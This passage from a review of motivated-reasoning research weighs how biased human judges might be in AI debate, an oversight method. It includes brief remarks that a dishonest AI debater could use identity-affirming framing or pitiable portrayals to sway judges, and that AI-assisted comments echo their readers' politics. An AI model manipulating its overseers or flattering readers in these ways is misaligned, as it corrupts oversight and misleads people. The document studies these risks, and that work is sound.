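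Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, gave 3,050 Americans a table about mask mandates in May 2021 and offered two thirds of them a dollar for a correct answer. They announced the payment before showing the data, so that it could also affect how carefully people read.

| Study and group | Congeniality gap, unpaid | Congeniality gap, paid |
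|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Sood, opponents of concealed handguns | 14 points | −4 points |
| Khanna and Sood, supporters of concealed handguns | 12 points | 14 points |
| Khanna and Sood, opponents of a higher minimum wage | 27 points | 16 points |
| Khanna and Sood, supporters of a higher minimum wage | −11 points | −7 points |
| Chung and colleagues, less numerate | 4 points | −1 point |
| Chung and colleagues, more numerate | 15 points | 9 points |

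For opponents of concealed handguns, 10 cents eliminated the gap. Their accuracy on uncongenial data rose from 41% to 57%, so some of them had apparently known the unwelcome answer or been able to work it out from memory. Supporters did not respond to the money, either here or in a later sample. This contrast deserves little weight, because the reduction among opponents was only just significant (18 points, with a standard error of 9), and the reduction among opponents of a higher minimum wage was not significant.

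Chung and colleagues' payment did not change overall accuracy, and its effect on the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. In an unplanned analysis, it reduced bias among conservatives but increased it among the more numerate liberals. Khanna and Sood had found the reverse, as the group that responded to payment in their study leaned liberal. These inconsistent results seem more likely to reflect samples too small for such comparisons than one side being more honest when paid. A dollar payment also can't help people who don't know how to compare the ratios, and only about 40% of people solved the mask problem, whether paid or not.

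Some of the congeniality gap therefore probably comes from insincere answers, but nobody can say how much. In their last study, Khanna and Sood also asked people how sure they were. Without payment, only 10% were both certain and wrong about the gun data, so many of the wrong answers were closer to guesses than to firm beliefs.

The payments also made people's ratings of the gun study depend more on whether they liked its result. Khanna and Sood asked participants to rate how convincing and well done the study was, from 0 to 10. Unpaid participants' ratings differed by only 0.08 depending on whether they liked the result, while paid participants rated the study 0.42 higher when they did. Among paid participants who had answered correctly, the difference was more than one point. Khanna and Sood describe bias as having a "whack-a-mole nature", since reducing it in one place makes it appear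 in another. But a judge who has just understood a surprising result also has a legitimate reason to doubt the researchers, as Judge B did, so these ratings could reflect prior belief too.

Similarly, a debate judge could concede that the honest debater has read the figures correctly but dismiss the study, and would still rule for the other side.

An insincere verdict harms training as much as a sincere mistake, because the developer rewards whichever debater the judge names and can't see what the judge privately believes. But an insincere verdict may be easier to prevent. Khanna and Sood report that in an earlier experiment with Markus Prior, stressing the importance of accuracy uncovered about as much motivated responding as offering a dollar. A developer could remind judges that accuracy matters even when nobody knows the answer.

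### What better evidence can do in a debate

Suppose the ban does reduce crime, and an honest debater presents Judge B with three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If she is relying only on her prior beliefs, she goes from 20% to 50%, then 80%, then 94%, and the honest debater wins. If she is protecting an identity and gives each piece a ratio of 1, she stays at 20%. If she gives each a ratio of one half, she ends at 3%, and presenting more evidence has hurt the honest debater's case.

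The evidence has to be something the judge can check. When the developer assigns the sides, a debater will assert its answer whether or not it is true, so the assertion alone has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change the judge's mind. A judge who distrusts a whole profession will give little weight to studies its members wrote. The honest debater has to address that distrust first, or find evidence that doesn't require trusting the profession, such as figures the judge can add up herself. This may be slow, but it can persuade a judge who wants to be right.

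In a short debate, the two kinds of judge can be impossible to tell apart by their verdicts. A judge who starts at 1% and updates perfectly will reach only 39% after the same three pieces of evidence, so she will vote for the wrong side, as an identity-protective judge does. If the developer asks for a probability before the debate and after each turn, they can see the first judge updating, and it makes sense to extend the debate. A judge who doesn't move at all is harder to interpret, because she may be protecting an identity or may consider every source in the debate worthless. A fact she can verify without trusting anyone is a better test for her.

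## Evidence from outside the United States

Most participants in the experiments described so far were American, and the topic was often gun control, which divides few other countries as sharply. When Connor and colleagues reviewed the research on motivated numeracy in 2020, they knew of only one study from outside the United States. A developer who hires debate judges in several countries needs to know whether the congeniality gap also appears outside the United States, whether it widens with numeracy, and whether the questions that identify biased Americans also identify biased Swedes or Britons.

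The relevant experiments come from Sweden, Britain and Australia. None is from Asia, Africa or Latin America, so they can't show that the bias is universal.

### Refugees and crime in Sweden

*Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake* (Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment conducted in December 2016 with 1,015 Swedish adults. Participants saw a table like the one about gun bans, showing how many Norwegian communities had seen crime rise or fall among those that had taken in refugees and those that had not. The researchers chose Norway so that people would read the data rather than rely on their views about Sweden.

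Opinion on refugees did not follow party lines closely in Sweden, so the researchers asked people whether they saw themselves more as "Swedes" or as "world citizens". By the definitions they supplied, Swedes believe they owe more help to each other than to foreigners, while world citizens believe everyone shares a responsibility to help everybody. These are the shares in each group who read the table correctly:

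| What the data support | Nationally oriented | Globally oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Crime rose where refugees settled | 69% | 51% |
| Crime fell where refugees settled | 42% | 62% |

The congeniality gap was 27 points for the nationally oriented and 12 points for the globally oriented. The two groups did not differ significantly on the skin cream problem. On the refugee problem, they differed by more than 30 points among people with strong identities, but not significantly among people who leaned only slightly towards one identity.

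This looks like identity protection, but the identity question closely resembles a question about refugee policy. Someone who believes Swedes should help other Swedes first may also have firm beliefs about refugees and crime, and could misread the table because of those beliefs.

*Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2024) found the bias on gender quotas as well as immigration. About 1,200 Swedes were given one table on refugees and crime and another on gender quotas and company performance. When the data linked refugees to less crime, nationally oriented people were 14 points less accurate than cosmopolitans. When the data linked quotas to worse performance, people who valued equality in the labour market over free choice were 13 points less accurate than those with the opposite priority. Half the participants had only 45 seconds per problem, which made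 them less accurate on both political problems but did not measurably change the bias.

### Immigration, Islam and Brexit in Britain

Connor and colleagues describe their sample as Western European, but 68% of the 746 participants were British, 2% were Dutch and most of the rest gave no nationality. The table used the numbers from the gun-ban experiment to show whether stricter border checks had made recent immigrants more or less radical. The researchers measured worldviews with Kahan's two scales, hierarchy versus egalitarianism and individualism versus communitarianism.

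Both scales predicted who would misread the data. Egalitarians and communitarians generally did better than other people, but they did worse when the data showed that strict border checks worked. Earlier critics had found the statements on such scales distinctly American, so it is useful that the scales can also be used to identify biased readers in Britain. The evidence is thin, though, because the two results were only just significant (p = 0.03 and p = 0.04) and came from an analysis that left out numeracy, even though egalitarians and communitarians were also somewhat more numerate. The researchers used the scales instead of a left–right question, so the experiment can't show which works better.

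Everyone in this experiment also spent ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table. Some used a website that pairs articles with rebuttals, and the others searched however they liked. Neither method produced more accurate answers, and only 43% of all answers were correct. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the research, so it can't show whether the research reduced the bias.

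Gustafsson and colleagues had British participants read about Muslim prayer rooms in German towns. They divided participants by right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that covers support for traditional morality and harsh punishment. In their second experiment, before anyone received help with the numbers, 64% of the most authoritarian participants answered correctly when the data linked prayer rooms to more extremism, and 31% did when the data linked them to less. Among the least authoritarian, the figures were 47% and 66%, respectively. The overall pattern was similar when the researchers grouped people as left or right, or as Labour or Conservative.

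In their first experiment, the most authoritarian participants were right about the skin cream 68% of the time when it worked and 36% when it didn't, averaged over both attempts at the problem. That gap is twice as large as their gap on prayer rooms, even though no group's standing depends on skin cream. Perhaps they expected medicines to work. The result did not recur in the second experiment, but it is a reason not to attribute every such gap to group loyalty.

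Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union gave people another identity to defend. Sumner, Scofield and colleagues (2023) ran six studies of Leave and Remain voters, with 11,225 participants in total, including experiments on motivated numeracy. Both sides were biased, and Leave voters tended to be more biased. *Learning Facts About Migration*, a University of Vienna study, similarly found the strongest bias among voters with very negative attitudes to asylum seekers. Some participants answered in a format that encouraged truthful reports, but this removed only part of the bias, so insincere answers don't seem to explain all of it.

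The tables about refugees and prayer rooms don't establish that opponents of immigration are the more biased side in Europe. If everyone leans slightly towards believing that refugees bring crime, that lean widens the congeniality gap of the nationally oriented and narrows that of the globally oriented. In the first Swedish experiment, an equal bias of 19.5 points on each side and a shared lean of 7.5 points would produce the gaps of 27 and 12.

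### Numeracy gives mixed results

The clearest support for motivated numeracy outside the United States comes from Australia. In *I'll See It When I Believe It*, Nurse and Grant gave 504 adults data about climate change and found that highly numerate people interpreted it in line with their attitudes.

The sample was small for a replication. In a note, Nurse and Grant cite an estimate that a replication needs at least 1,036 people for a 95% chance of detecting the original effect. They also found apparent bias among supporters of One Nation, a right-wing populist party, in one version of the skin cream problem. They suggest that this may have been due to chance, and they used the other version as their comparison for the rest of the analysis because its results were closer to those of other researchers. Choosing a comparison after seeing the results makes a finding less secure, though the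 choice may have been sensible.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024), the other study of climate change, used two British samples. Each participant read two invented studies with opposite results on whether strict rules reduce carbon emissions. Numeracy did not significantly change how far people favoured the result they liked. The first sample was inconclusive, but the second, twice as large, provided moderate evidence that numeracy makes no difference to this bias.

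| Study | Participants | Topic | Did the bias grow with numeracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians | Climate change | Yes |
| Hutmacher and colleagues | 556 and 1,198 UK residents | Rules on carbon emissions | No |
| Connor and colleagues | 746, mostly British | Border checks | No sign, but the test was weak |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | 974 UK residents | Prayer rooms | No |
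| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 Swedes | Refugees and crime | No, and it may have shrunk |
| Strömbäck and colleagues | About 1,200 Swedes | Refugees and crime | No, it shrank |
| Strömbäck and colleagues | The same people | Gender quotas | Yes, in one analysis |

Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 participants but could afford fewer than half. They calculated that they could reliably detect a widening of the bias only if it explained about 0.8% of the variation in answers. The bias explained 0.4% to 0.5%, so the widening would have had to be larger than the bias for them to detect it reliably. Their numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, which makes it hard to distinguish good reasoners from very good ones.

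The Swedish results on refugees and gender quotas are the most puzzling because they came from the same people doing the same kind of task. Strömbäck and colleagues conclude that the role of numeracy depends on the topic. That could be right, but the gap on gender quotas widened with numeracy only when they used the full range of people's opinions. When they split people into two camps, the gap was about the same at every level of numeracy. They also showed everyone the same result on each topic, so they couldn't check whether the pattern reversed when the data pointed the other way.

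Nationality probably doesn't explain why most of these results differ from the original experiment's, since Stagnaro and colleagues found no widening among Americans either. The case for avoiding numerate judges looks no stronger abroad than in the United States.

### Why climate surveys can mislead

Researchers have compared many more countries by survey than by experiment. Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018) found that conservative ideology predicted scepticism about climate change more strongly and consistently in the United States than in the other countries they surveyed. Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed (2021) found that in more developed countries, right-wing ideology weakened the positive link between education and belief in climate change but did not reverse it. In less developed countries, more education was associated with greater belief regardless of ideology.

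These patterns fit the idea that climate change has become a sign of group membership mainly in some rich countries. But like the American surveys, they show what people believe, not how people judge new evidence. Countries also differ in many ways, so a correlation with economic development could instead come from differences in schooling, the press or the strength of the oil industry.

In the British climate experiment, right-leaning participants were less supportive of strict rules on emissions, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.30 in the two samples. A survey of attitudes alone would have shown an ideological divide, but the experiment found almost no correlation between ideology and bias in reading the data (−0.06 and −0.02). People's attitudes to the rules did predict bias, but only weakly (0.09 and 0.11). If ideology affected people's reading only through those attitudes, its correlation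 with bias would be about −0.03 (roughly −0.3 × 0.1), which is too small to detect in samples of this size.

An American experiment with the same design produced a much larger effect. In *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2021), 417 Americans read studies of mask mandates in schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. The correlation between attitudes to masks and bias was 0.34. The country and the topic both changed between the two experiments, so either could explain the difference. Party can't explain the American result, because 331 of the participants were Republicans and the researchers had recruited people to cover the full range of opinion about masks.

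### Charged issues and sorted parties

One explanation for such differences is that different issues signal group membership in different countries. Strömbäck and colleagues avoided guns and climate change partly because they expected these issues to divide Swedes less than Americans. The explanation is plausible and fits the large effect for masks in America and the small one for carbon rules in Britain. However, researchers have mostly tested each country on topics they expected to divide it. Testing the explanation properly would require giving people in several countries the same tables on guns, refugees and the climate, and checking whether the bias is stronger on the issues that are more controversial in each country.

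Another explanation is that countries differ in party sorting, or how closely people's party matches their views on other issues. In Lind and colleagues' sample, about 85% of people who would vote for the right-wing Moderate Party placed themselves on the right, but only 51% were nationally oriented. Knowing that a Swede votes for the Moderates therefore doesn't help much in predicting how she will read a table about refugees.

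When political sides only loosely match people's identities, comparing left and right can make a large identity bias look small. Suppose nationally and globally oriented people differ by 20 points in how accurately they read a table, and only this identity affects their accuracy. If 70% of people on the right and 30% of people on the left are nationally oriented, which is about equivalent to the correlation of 0.40 in the Swedish sample, the left and right will differ by only 8 points (40% of 20). They would differ by the full 20 if everyone on the right were nationally oriented and everyone on the left globally oriented. Lind and colleagues found a weaker version of the same bias when they grouped people by left and right.

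The explanations are compatible, since an issue can divide a country bitterly without dividing its parties. The Swedish evidence suggests that refugees are such an issue. Party sorting alone can't explain the weak British climate effect, because Hutmacher and colleagues measured attitudes to carbon rules directly and still found little bias.

A test of judges built around American controversies would miss some of the bias in an international pool. A Swedish judge might read the gun-ban table correctly whichever result it shows, because nobody she knows cares about American gun law, but misread evidence about refugees. Asking which party she supports wouldn't reliably reveal this bias either. A developer would need to find out which issues divide people in each country and ask judges about them directly.

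Even a test on the right issue would need many questions per judge. Most of these experiments compare groups and show each person only one table, which is not enough to measure an individual's bias. Hutmacher and colleagues' design gives each person a bias score, because each person reads two studies with opposite results. But attitudes explained only about 1% of the variation in those scores in Britain and 12% in the American mask experiment. Much of the rest probably came from guessing and arithmetic mistakes, so a developer who rejected judges on the basis of two tables would mostly reject people who have trouble reading tables.

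## Whether professional judges and domain experts are less exposed

A developer could hire from a profession that already trains its members to set their loyalties aside, instead of testing recruits one at a time. Courts expect this of judges, and scientific journals expect it of reviewers. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) report that about three quarters of Americans think judges base decisions on their personal political views, but argue that the public is probably wrong, at least within the law.

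### The argument from professional habit

The argument rests on the claim that training builds habits of attention, many of them unconscious. Strong chess players win because thousands of hours of play have taught them to recognise promising positions, not because they calculate more moves ahead than other people. A doctor has to suspect a disease before she knows which test to order, and she suspects it because the symptoms fit a pattern she has learned. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn thought lawyers had a similar ability, which he called "situation sense". It lets them agree about most cases even when the law's wording allows several answers.

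These habits direct a professional's attention to what matters for the task. Identity-protective cognition often depends on something irrelevant, such as whether the defendant is a political ally. A judge who is looking at the wording and purpose of a statute should therefore be less affected by the defendant's politics. She has no such habits outside the law, so the argument gives no reason to expect her to be less biased than anyone else there.

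There is good evidence that experts in chess and medicine have such habits. But Howard Margolis, whose account of expert judgement Kahan and colleagues rely on, thought that experts make their habits reliable by reviewing their successes and failures. A chess player finds out when a move was bad. A judge may learn that a higher court disagreed with her, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that an opinion's legal correctness is intrinsically difficult to measure. Legal training could therefore teach judges to agree with one another without teaching them to decide cases correctly.

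The argument also works only if identity is irrelevant to the question. A defendant's politics have nothing to do with whether he dropped litter. But whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on what people value, so a debate judge who ignored values altogether could not answer that question.

Judges reason more carefully than most people. A sample of 250 state judges averaged 1.23 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, compared with about 0.65 for the general public. If Kahan is right that reflective people are better at defending their group's beliefs, judges should be more biased than average unless their professional habits prevent it.

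### Water in the desert and a leak to a clinic

Kahan and colleagues tested the argument on 253 sitting state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They recruited most of the judges at judicial conferences and the students at Harvard, Yale, Temple, and William & Mary. Everyone judged two invented cases, each of which depended on how to interpret an ambiguous law.

In the littering case, the defendants had left 400 large, reusable water containers in a wildlife preserve on the Mexican border. Participants had to decide whether this counted as depositing "junk" or "debris". Half read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing the border illegally, and the other half that they were construction workers who would drink the water themselves while building a border fence. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to be more likely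 to rule against the aid workers, and egalitarian communitarians to be more likely to rule against the builders.

In the leak case, a police officer gave a family-planning centre confidential information, warning it that a job applicant secretly belonged to the other side of the abortion dispute. The centre supported abortion rights in one version and opposed abortion in the other. The law punished officials who "knowingly" violated it, and the officer said he hadn't known the law existed. Participants had to decide whether that was a defence. The researchers expected hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists each to be more lenient toward an officer who had helped their own side.

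Members of the public behaved as predicted. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% found that the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% found that the builders had. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% found that the aid workers had broken the law and 74% found that the builders had. The next table gives estimates of how much more likely people were, in percentage points, to find a violation when that verdict suited their outlook.

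| Group | Littering case | Leak case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
| Judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

Clear majorities of judges and lawyers excused the defendants in the littering case and found a violation in the leak case, whichever version they read. Judges and the public differed by 27 points (±14), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

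It is less certain that the judges had no bias at all. The judges' results fit zero bias about 20 times better than a bias of 10 points, but only about three times better than a bias of 5 points. The lawyers' results fit zero and 5 points equally well. The law students' average bias could be anywhere from zero to as large as the public's.

Judges and lawyers didn't differ measurably, which suggests that any protection comes from legal training and practice rather than from being a judge. That would help developers, since lawyers are much easier to hire than judges. But these people weren't randomly assigned to legal careers, so the lawyers may have been unusually good at following rules before their legal training.

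### What judges believe outside the courtroom

Participants also rated the seriousness of risks to society, including global warming, nuclear power, marijuana legalisation and teenage pregnancy. The judges and lawyers divided along cultural lines on these risks much as the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgement protects people only while they are doing the work they were trained for.

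That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on an uneven comparison. The legal cases tested how people reason, while the risk survey, like the earlier climate change surveys, recorded only what they believe. Giving judges the gun-ban table would have directly tested how they reason outside the law.

### How far the result can be trusted

The cases were hypothetical, so the rulings would not harm a litigant, appear in a newspaper or reach a judge's friends. A real case would put more pressure on a judge to please her group, but she would also have to give reasons that a higher court could examine. It is hard to say which pressure would be stronger.

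The judges were also volunteers, and the invitation described the study as being about legal reasoning. Those who agreed may have been more confident of their impartiality than their colleagues, or more careful because academics were watching. Some may have found it odd that immigration featured so much in a case about litter.

A more serious problem is that the legal question may have been too easy for lawyers. Kahan and colleagues chose laws whose wording allowed either answer, and the public often split almost evenly. But among lawyers with the two outlooks that should have led them to disagree about the leak, between 82% and 95% found a violation, depending on outlook and version. Law students learn early that ignorance of the law is rarely an excuse, and many participants may have just applied that rule.

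A bias is also hard to detect when nearly everyone agrees. Among the public, hierarchical communitarians found a violation 53% of the time when the officer had helped the centre that supported abortion rights and 39% when he had helped the one that opposed abortion. The same change in odds would move a group from 93% to 88%, and a sample of 217 lawyers is far too small to detect a 5-point gap. The littering case is better evidence because only about a third of lawyers found a violation, so a bias as strong as the public's would have produced a gap of more than 20 points. The estimated gap was −1 point.

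Neither case had a correct answer that the researchers could check. They measured whether judges with different outlooks agreed. Agreement may be enough for a court, because people need the law to be consistent, but an AI debate needs a judge who picks the true answer.

### Likeable litigants and the death penalty

Judges are not immune to all irrelevant influences. Earlier experiments found that they had only limited resistance to errors such as hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was always likely to happen.

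Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) found that judges also favour people they sympathise with. As Kahan and colleagues describe the experiments, judges were more willing to accept a medical-marijuana claim from a married accountant with three children than from an unemployed 19-year-old on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend. Bankruptcy judges were more willing to cancel a student's credit-card debt if she had spent the money visiting her sick mother and buying her medicine than if she had spent it on a spring-break holiday.

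Kahan and colleagues reply that the law partly justified these decisions. The statute required a serious or debilitating condition, and the accountant had severe pain from bone cancer while the young man had occasional mild seizures. In the bankruptcy case, what each student had bought was relevant to whether she had borrowed honestly. These are fair criticisms, and liberal and conservative judges reacted alike, so the experiments provide little evidence of identity protection. Sympathy could still be a problem in AI debate, because a debater who learned to make one side look pitiable would sway liberal and conservative judges in the same direction, and a politically mixed panel would not cancel the error.

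An older experiment by Redding and Reppucci (1999) is closer to a policy debate. They gave judges and law students social-science research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Political views affected whether the students, but not the judges, would admit the research as evidence. In both groups, however, political views predicted how much weight they would give the research in deciding whether the death penalty was constitutional.

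Kahan and colleagues don't count the second result as bias, because the constitutional question partly depends on values that the law leaves to the judge. That may be a good defence of the judges, but it should do little to reassure a developer, because a debate about whether a country should keep the death penalty is much more like the constitutional question than the admissibility question.

### Politics in real rulings

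Political scientists have also studied thousands of actual decisions. They typically classify federal judges by the party of the president who appointed them, and find that this helps predict how the judges vote. In appeals courts, where three judges hear a case together, the politics of a judge's two colleagues can strengthen or weaken this pattern.

Kahan and colleagues object to measuring judges' political bias from court rulings, partly because people rarely go to court when they know how any judge would rule. If 99.99% of disputes never reached a judge for that reason, a study of the remaining 0.01% would greatly exaggerate the role of politics in law. This selection can also hide bias. If all judges leaned the same way, people on the losing side would stop bringing cases, and court records would not show the bias.

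The other objection is that researchers count any ruling for a union as liberal and any ruling for management as conservative, whatever the judge's reason. Justice William Douglas thought antitrust law should keep economic power dispersed, while Judge Robert Bork thought it should benefit consumers. Their views matched their politics, but both were recognised readings of the law.

Both objections weaken the claim that judges are just politicians, but they are less reassuring for someone who wants to use judges in AI debate. A developer doesn't need a debate to settle questions on which every competent judge already agrees. The remaining questions resemble the cases that people do take to court, and in those cases a judge's politics helps predict the ruling.

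### Reviewers who know the conclusion

Scientists who review each other's work are supposed to judge the method, whatever the result. This is a core skill of their profession, so if professional habit protects anyone from identity-protective cognition, it should protect scientists during peer review.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two experiments that tested this. In a study by Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The manuscript had two versions, which differed only in whether the activists had greater or less well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated it significantly higher when it reported greater well-being. Finseraas and colleagues later showed Norwegian researchers an invented study of relations between a majority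 and a minority population. Those who read a conclusion with left-liberal implications rated the quality of the same research design higher.

Prior belief may explain some of this, but the reviewers could read the study's methods, so they should have had less reason to judge it by its result. These experiments are evidence that a profession's habits don't always protect its members, even when they are doing its work. They also suggest that, as a precaution, debate judges should assess a study's methods before either debater reveals what it found.

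### One dataset, many answers

Scientists' politics could also influence how they choose to analyse data. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, had 73 teams use the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams came to widely different conclusions. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted their results, and more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained even after the organisers had catalogued every decision they could identify.

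Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one, because they could choose between different measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, from pensions to housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate the common situation where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. This freedom is useful for studying bias because a researcher's politics could influence which measures they choose.

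Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the results of 71 of the teams, using what the researchers had said beforehand about whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. They argued that the original analysis could not have found an effect of politics that worked through the teams' design choices, because it compared teams that had made the same choices.

In the raw results, 11.9% of the estimates from anti-immigration teams were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams. The two groups' average estimates hardly differed. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for things like academic discipline and experience, the gap between the groups was as large as a move from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Five design choices, such as whether to count the immigrants living in a country or those arriving each year, accounted for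 about two thirds of that gap.

Researchers dispute whether this effect is real. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the figures but found that the way Borjas and Breznau had coded a variable effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny making a coding error and stand by their conclusions. A commentary, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, reports that the critics found no significant effect in any of 81 reasonable alternative analyses.

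The critics seem to have the stronger case. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the large effect appears only after adjusting for discipline. It also isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration would want, since someone who favours both immigration and a small welfare state might be pleased to find that immigration undermines the welfare state. But weak evidence of bias doesn't show that the researchers were impartial. With so much unexplained variation between teams, a moderate political bias could easily go unnoticed.

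Other researchers in the project had scored each team's planned analysis without seeing its results or knowing whose it was. Borjas and Breznau found that the moderate teams received the highest average score. This may only mean that the reviewers preferred conventional methods, but the scoring shows that expert reviewers can evaluate an analysis without knowing which side it helps.

### Politicians and data tables

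Politicians handle policy evidence as part of their job, and Danish researchers have tested whether this makes them better at reading it. In late 2014 they invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to join experiments modelled on the gun-ban table. In one experiment, 889 councillors saw how many people were satisfied with each of two elderly-care providers. The councillors had to work out the satisfaction rates, which were 83% and 75%, for themselves.

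The councillors' politics had no clear relation to their answers when the providers in the table were labelled A and B. With the labels "municipal" and "private", councillors were right 92% of the time if the result fully suited their views on privatisation and 57% of the time if it fully contradicted them. For ordinary Danes, the figures were 83% and 32%. The councillors were more accurate than the public, but the effect of attitudes did not differ significantly between the two groups.

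Danish councils are responsible for elderly care and regularly decide whether to contract it out, so the table dealt with the councillors' own field. Their experience did not remove the bias, whether the bias came from party loyalty or from sincere belief about privatisation.

Two attempts to reduce the bias increased it among politicians. When the researchers gave councillors more evidence, all pointing to the same conclusion, prior attitudes influenced their answers more. In another experiment, telling some participants that they would have to justify their evaluation reduced the influence of prior attitudes among the public but increased it among the politicians, even though both groups in a related experiment put more effort into the task when they had to justify themselves.

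A likely reason is that voters and colleagues expect politicians to be consistent. Having to justify an answer reminds ordinary people that they could be wrong, but it may remind politicians of what they have already said in public. Asking debate judges to write down the reasons for their verdicts could therefore work well with most people but badly with anyone who has a public position to defend.

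### Which habits would suit a debate

Professionals seem to resist the influence of identity best when their field has an accepted rule about which considerations count and that rule makes identity irrelevant. The littering case met both conditions. Scientific reviewers also have a rule that they should judge a study by its method, but they don't reliably follow it when they know the result. Politicians are expected to be loyal to a position as part of their job.

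Feedback probably matters too, though none of these experiments varied it. Professionals may get feedback on only some of their decisions. A judge who releases a defendant before trial can find out whether he returns to court, but if she detains him, she never learns whether he would have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that computer predictions of such outcomes have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Judges often override the predictions, and there is little evidence about when overriding them makes decisions better or worse. In a debate about policy or values, a judge might never get any feedback.

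No profession has habits that clearly fit such debates. Lawyers probably come closest, because they are used to hearing two sides, keeping to the question and disregarding who benefits from the answer. A developer could make better use of these habits by giving lawyers a narrow question and a written standard. "Does this study meet these criteria for showing that the minimum wage reduced employment?" resembles statutory interpretation in a way that "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" does not. But somebody still has to choose the criteria and make the value judgement, and lawyers have no special training in either.

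Economists know more than lay judges about the evidence on employment, and Kahan and colleagues think their findings give some reason to expect experts on risk to be impartial within their own fields. But the Cultural Cognition Project also raises the possibility that experts agree on a position because accepting it has become a sign of competence in their field. A panel of economists might unanimously reject a debater's argument because it is wrong or because taking it seriously would embarrass them in front of their colleagues, and the developer couldn't tell which from the verdict.

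## Presenting evidence so that it affirms a judge's identity

If every judge a developer can find is prone to identity-protective cognition, an honest debater might still persuade them with identity-affirming framing, which means presenting evidence so that accepting it fits, or at least doesn't threaten, their group identity. A judge who would otherwise reject sound evidence to protect her standing in her group should then be able to weigh it properly. But a dishonest debater can present bad evidence in the same way.

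### Changing the frame and changing the evidence

Researchers have tested three forms of this framing:

- **Affirming the person:** before seeing the evidence, people think about something else they value in themselves, such as a friendship or a skill. This need not have any connection with the subject of the evidence.
- **Attaching a welcome solution or story:** evidence of a problem comes with a remedy that the group likes.
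- **Arguing from the audience's own moral values:** the speaker supports a conclusion with the values that matter most to the listener, even if they aren't the speaker's own.

In all three, the evidence is supposed to stay the same. A debater who leaves out an inconvenient result or exaggerates a finding is changing the evidence. An AI that adjusts its conclusion to please the reader isn't framing either. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) found that Reddit comments probably written with AI help were more likely than others to echo the political stance of the post they answered. The researchers could infer AI use only from the writing. A debater with an assigned side can't agree with the judge in this way, so it has to make its own side easier to accept.

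Moral arguments are the hardest to separate from the evidence, because a new moral argument is usually also a new reason. Someone who learns that a health programme would help veterans may gain a new reason to support it. That reason is relevant to whether the programme is a good idea, but not to whether it would reduce deaths.

### Affirming the person first

According to self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988, people want to see themselves as good and capable, and their group is only one source of that self-image. Thinking about another source should make it less painful to accept that the group is wrong about something.

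Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007), in *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, tested this with a report that criticised US foreign policy and suggested it had helped create the conditions for the September 11 attacks. In a pilot study, half the participants wrote about a personal value they had lived up to, and the rest about one they had failed to live up to. To vary what was on participants' minds, the experimenter either wore a small American flag pin and said the study was about current events, or wore a white lab coat and said it was about rational judgement.

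In three of the four combinations, patriotic participants rated the report lower than unpatriotic ones did, and patriotism accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings. The link disappeared only among people who saw the flag and wrote about living up to a value. Among people who saw the lab coat, the bias remained whichever essay they wrote, which is a reason to doubt that telling judges to be rational is enough. But the pilot had no neutral essay, so part of the difference may have arisen because writing about a failure made the other participants defensive.

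The three main studies had similar results. Affirmation made patriots more open to the report when the researchers had emphasised standing up for one's convictions, but not when they had emphasised rationality. It also made pro-choice students more willing to compromise in a negotiation about abortion law when their convictions were on their minds, but less willing when the emphasis was on compromise.

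These studies had only 43, 35 and 39 students, and each depended on an interaction between affirmation and emphasis. With 43 people, such an interaction is significant only if affirmation's effect differs between the two conditions by at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a short essay.

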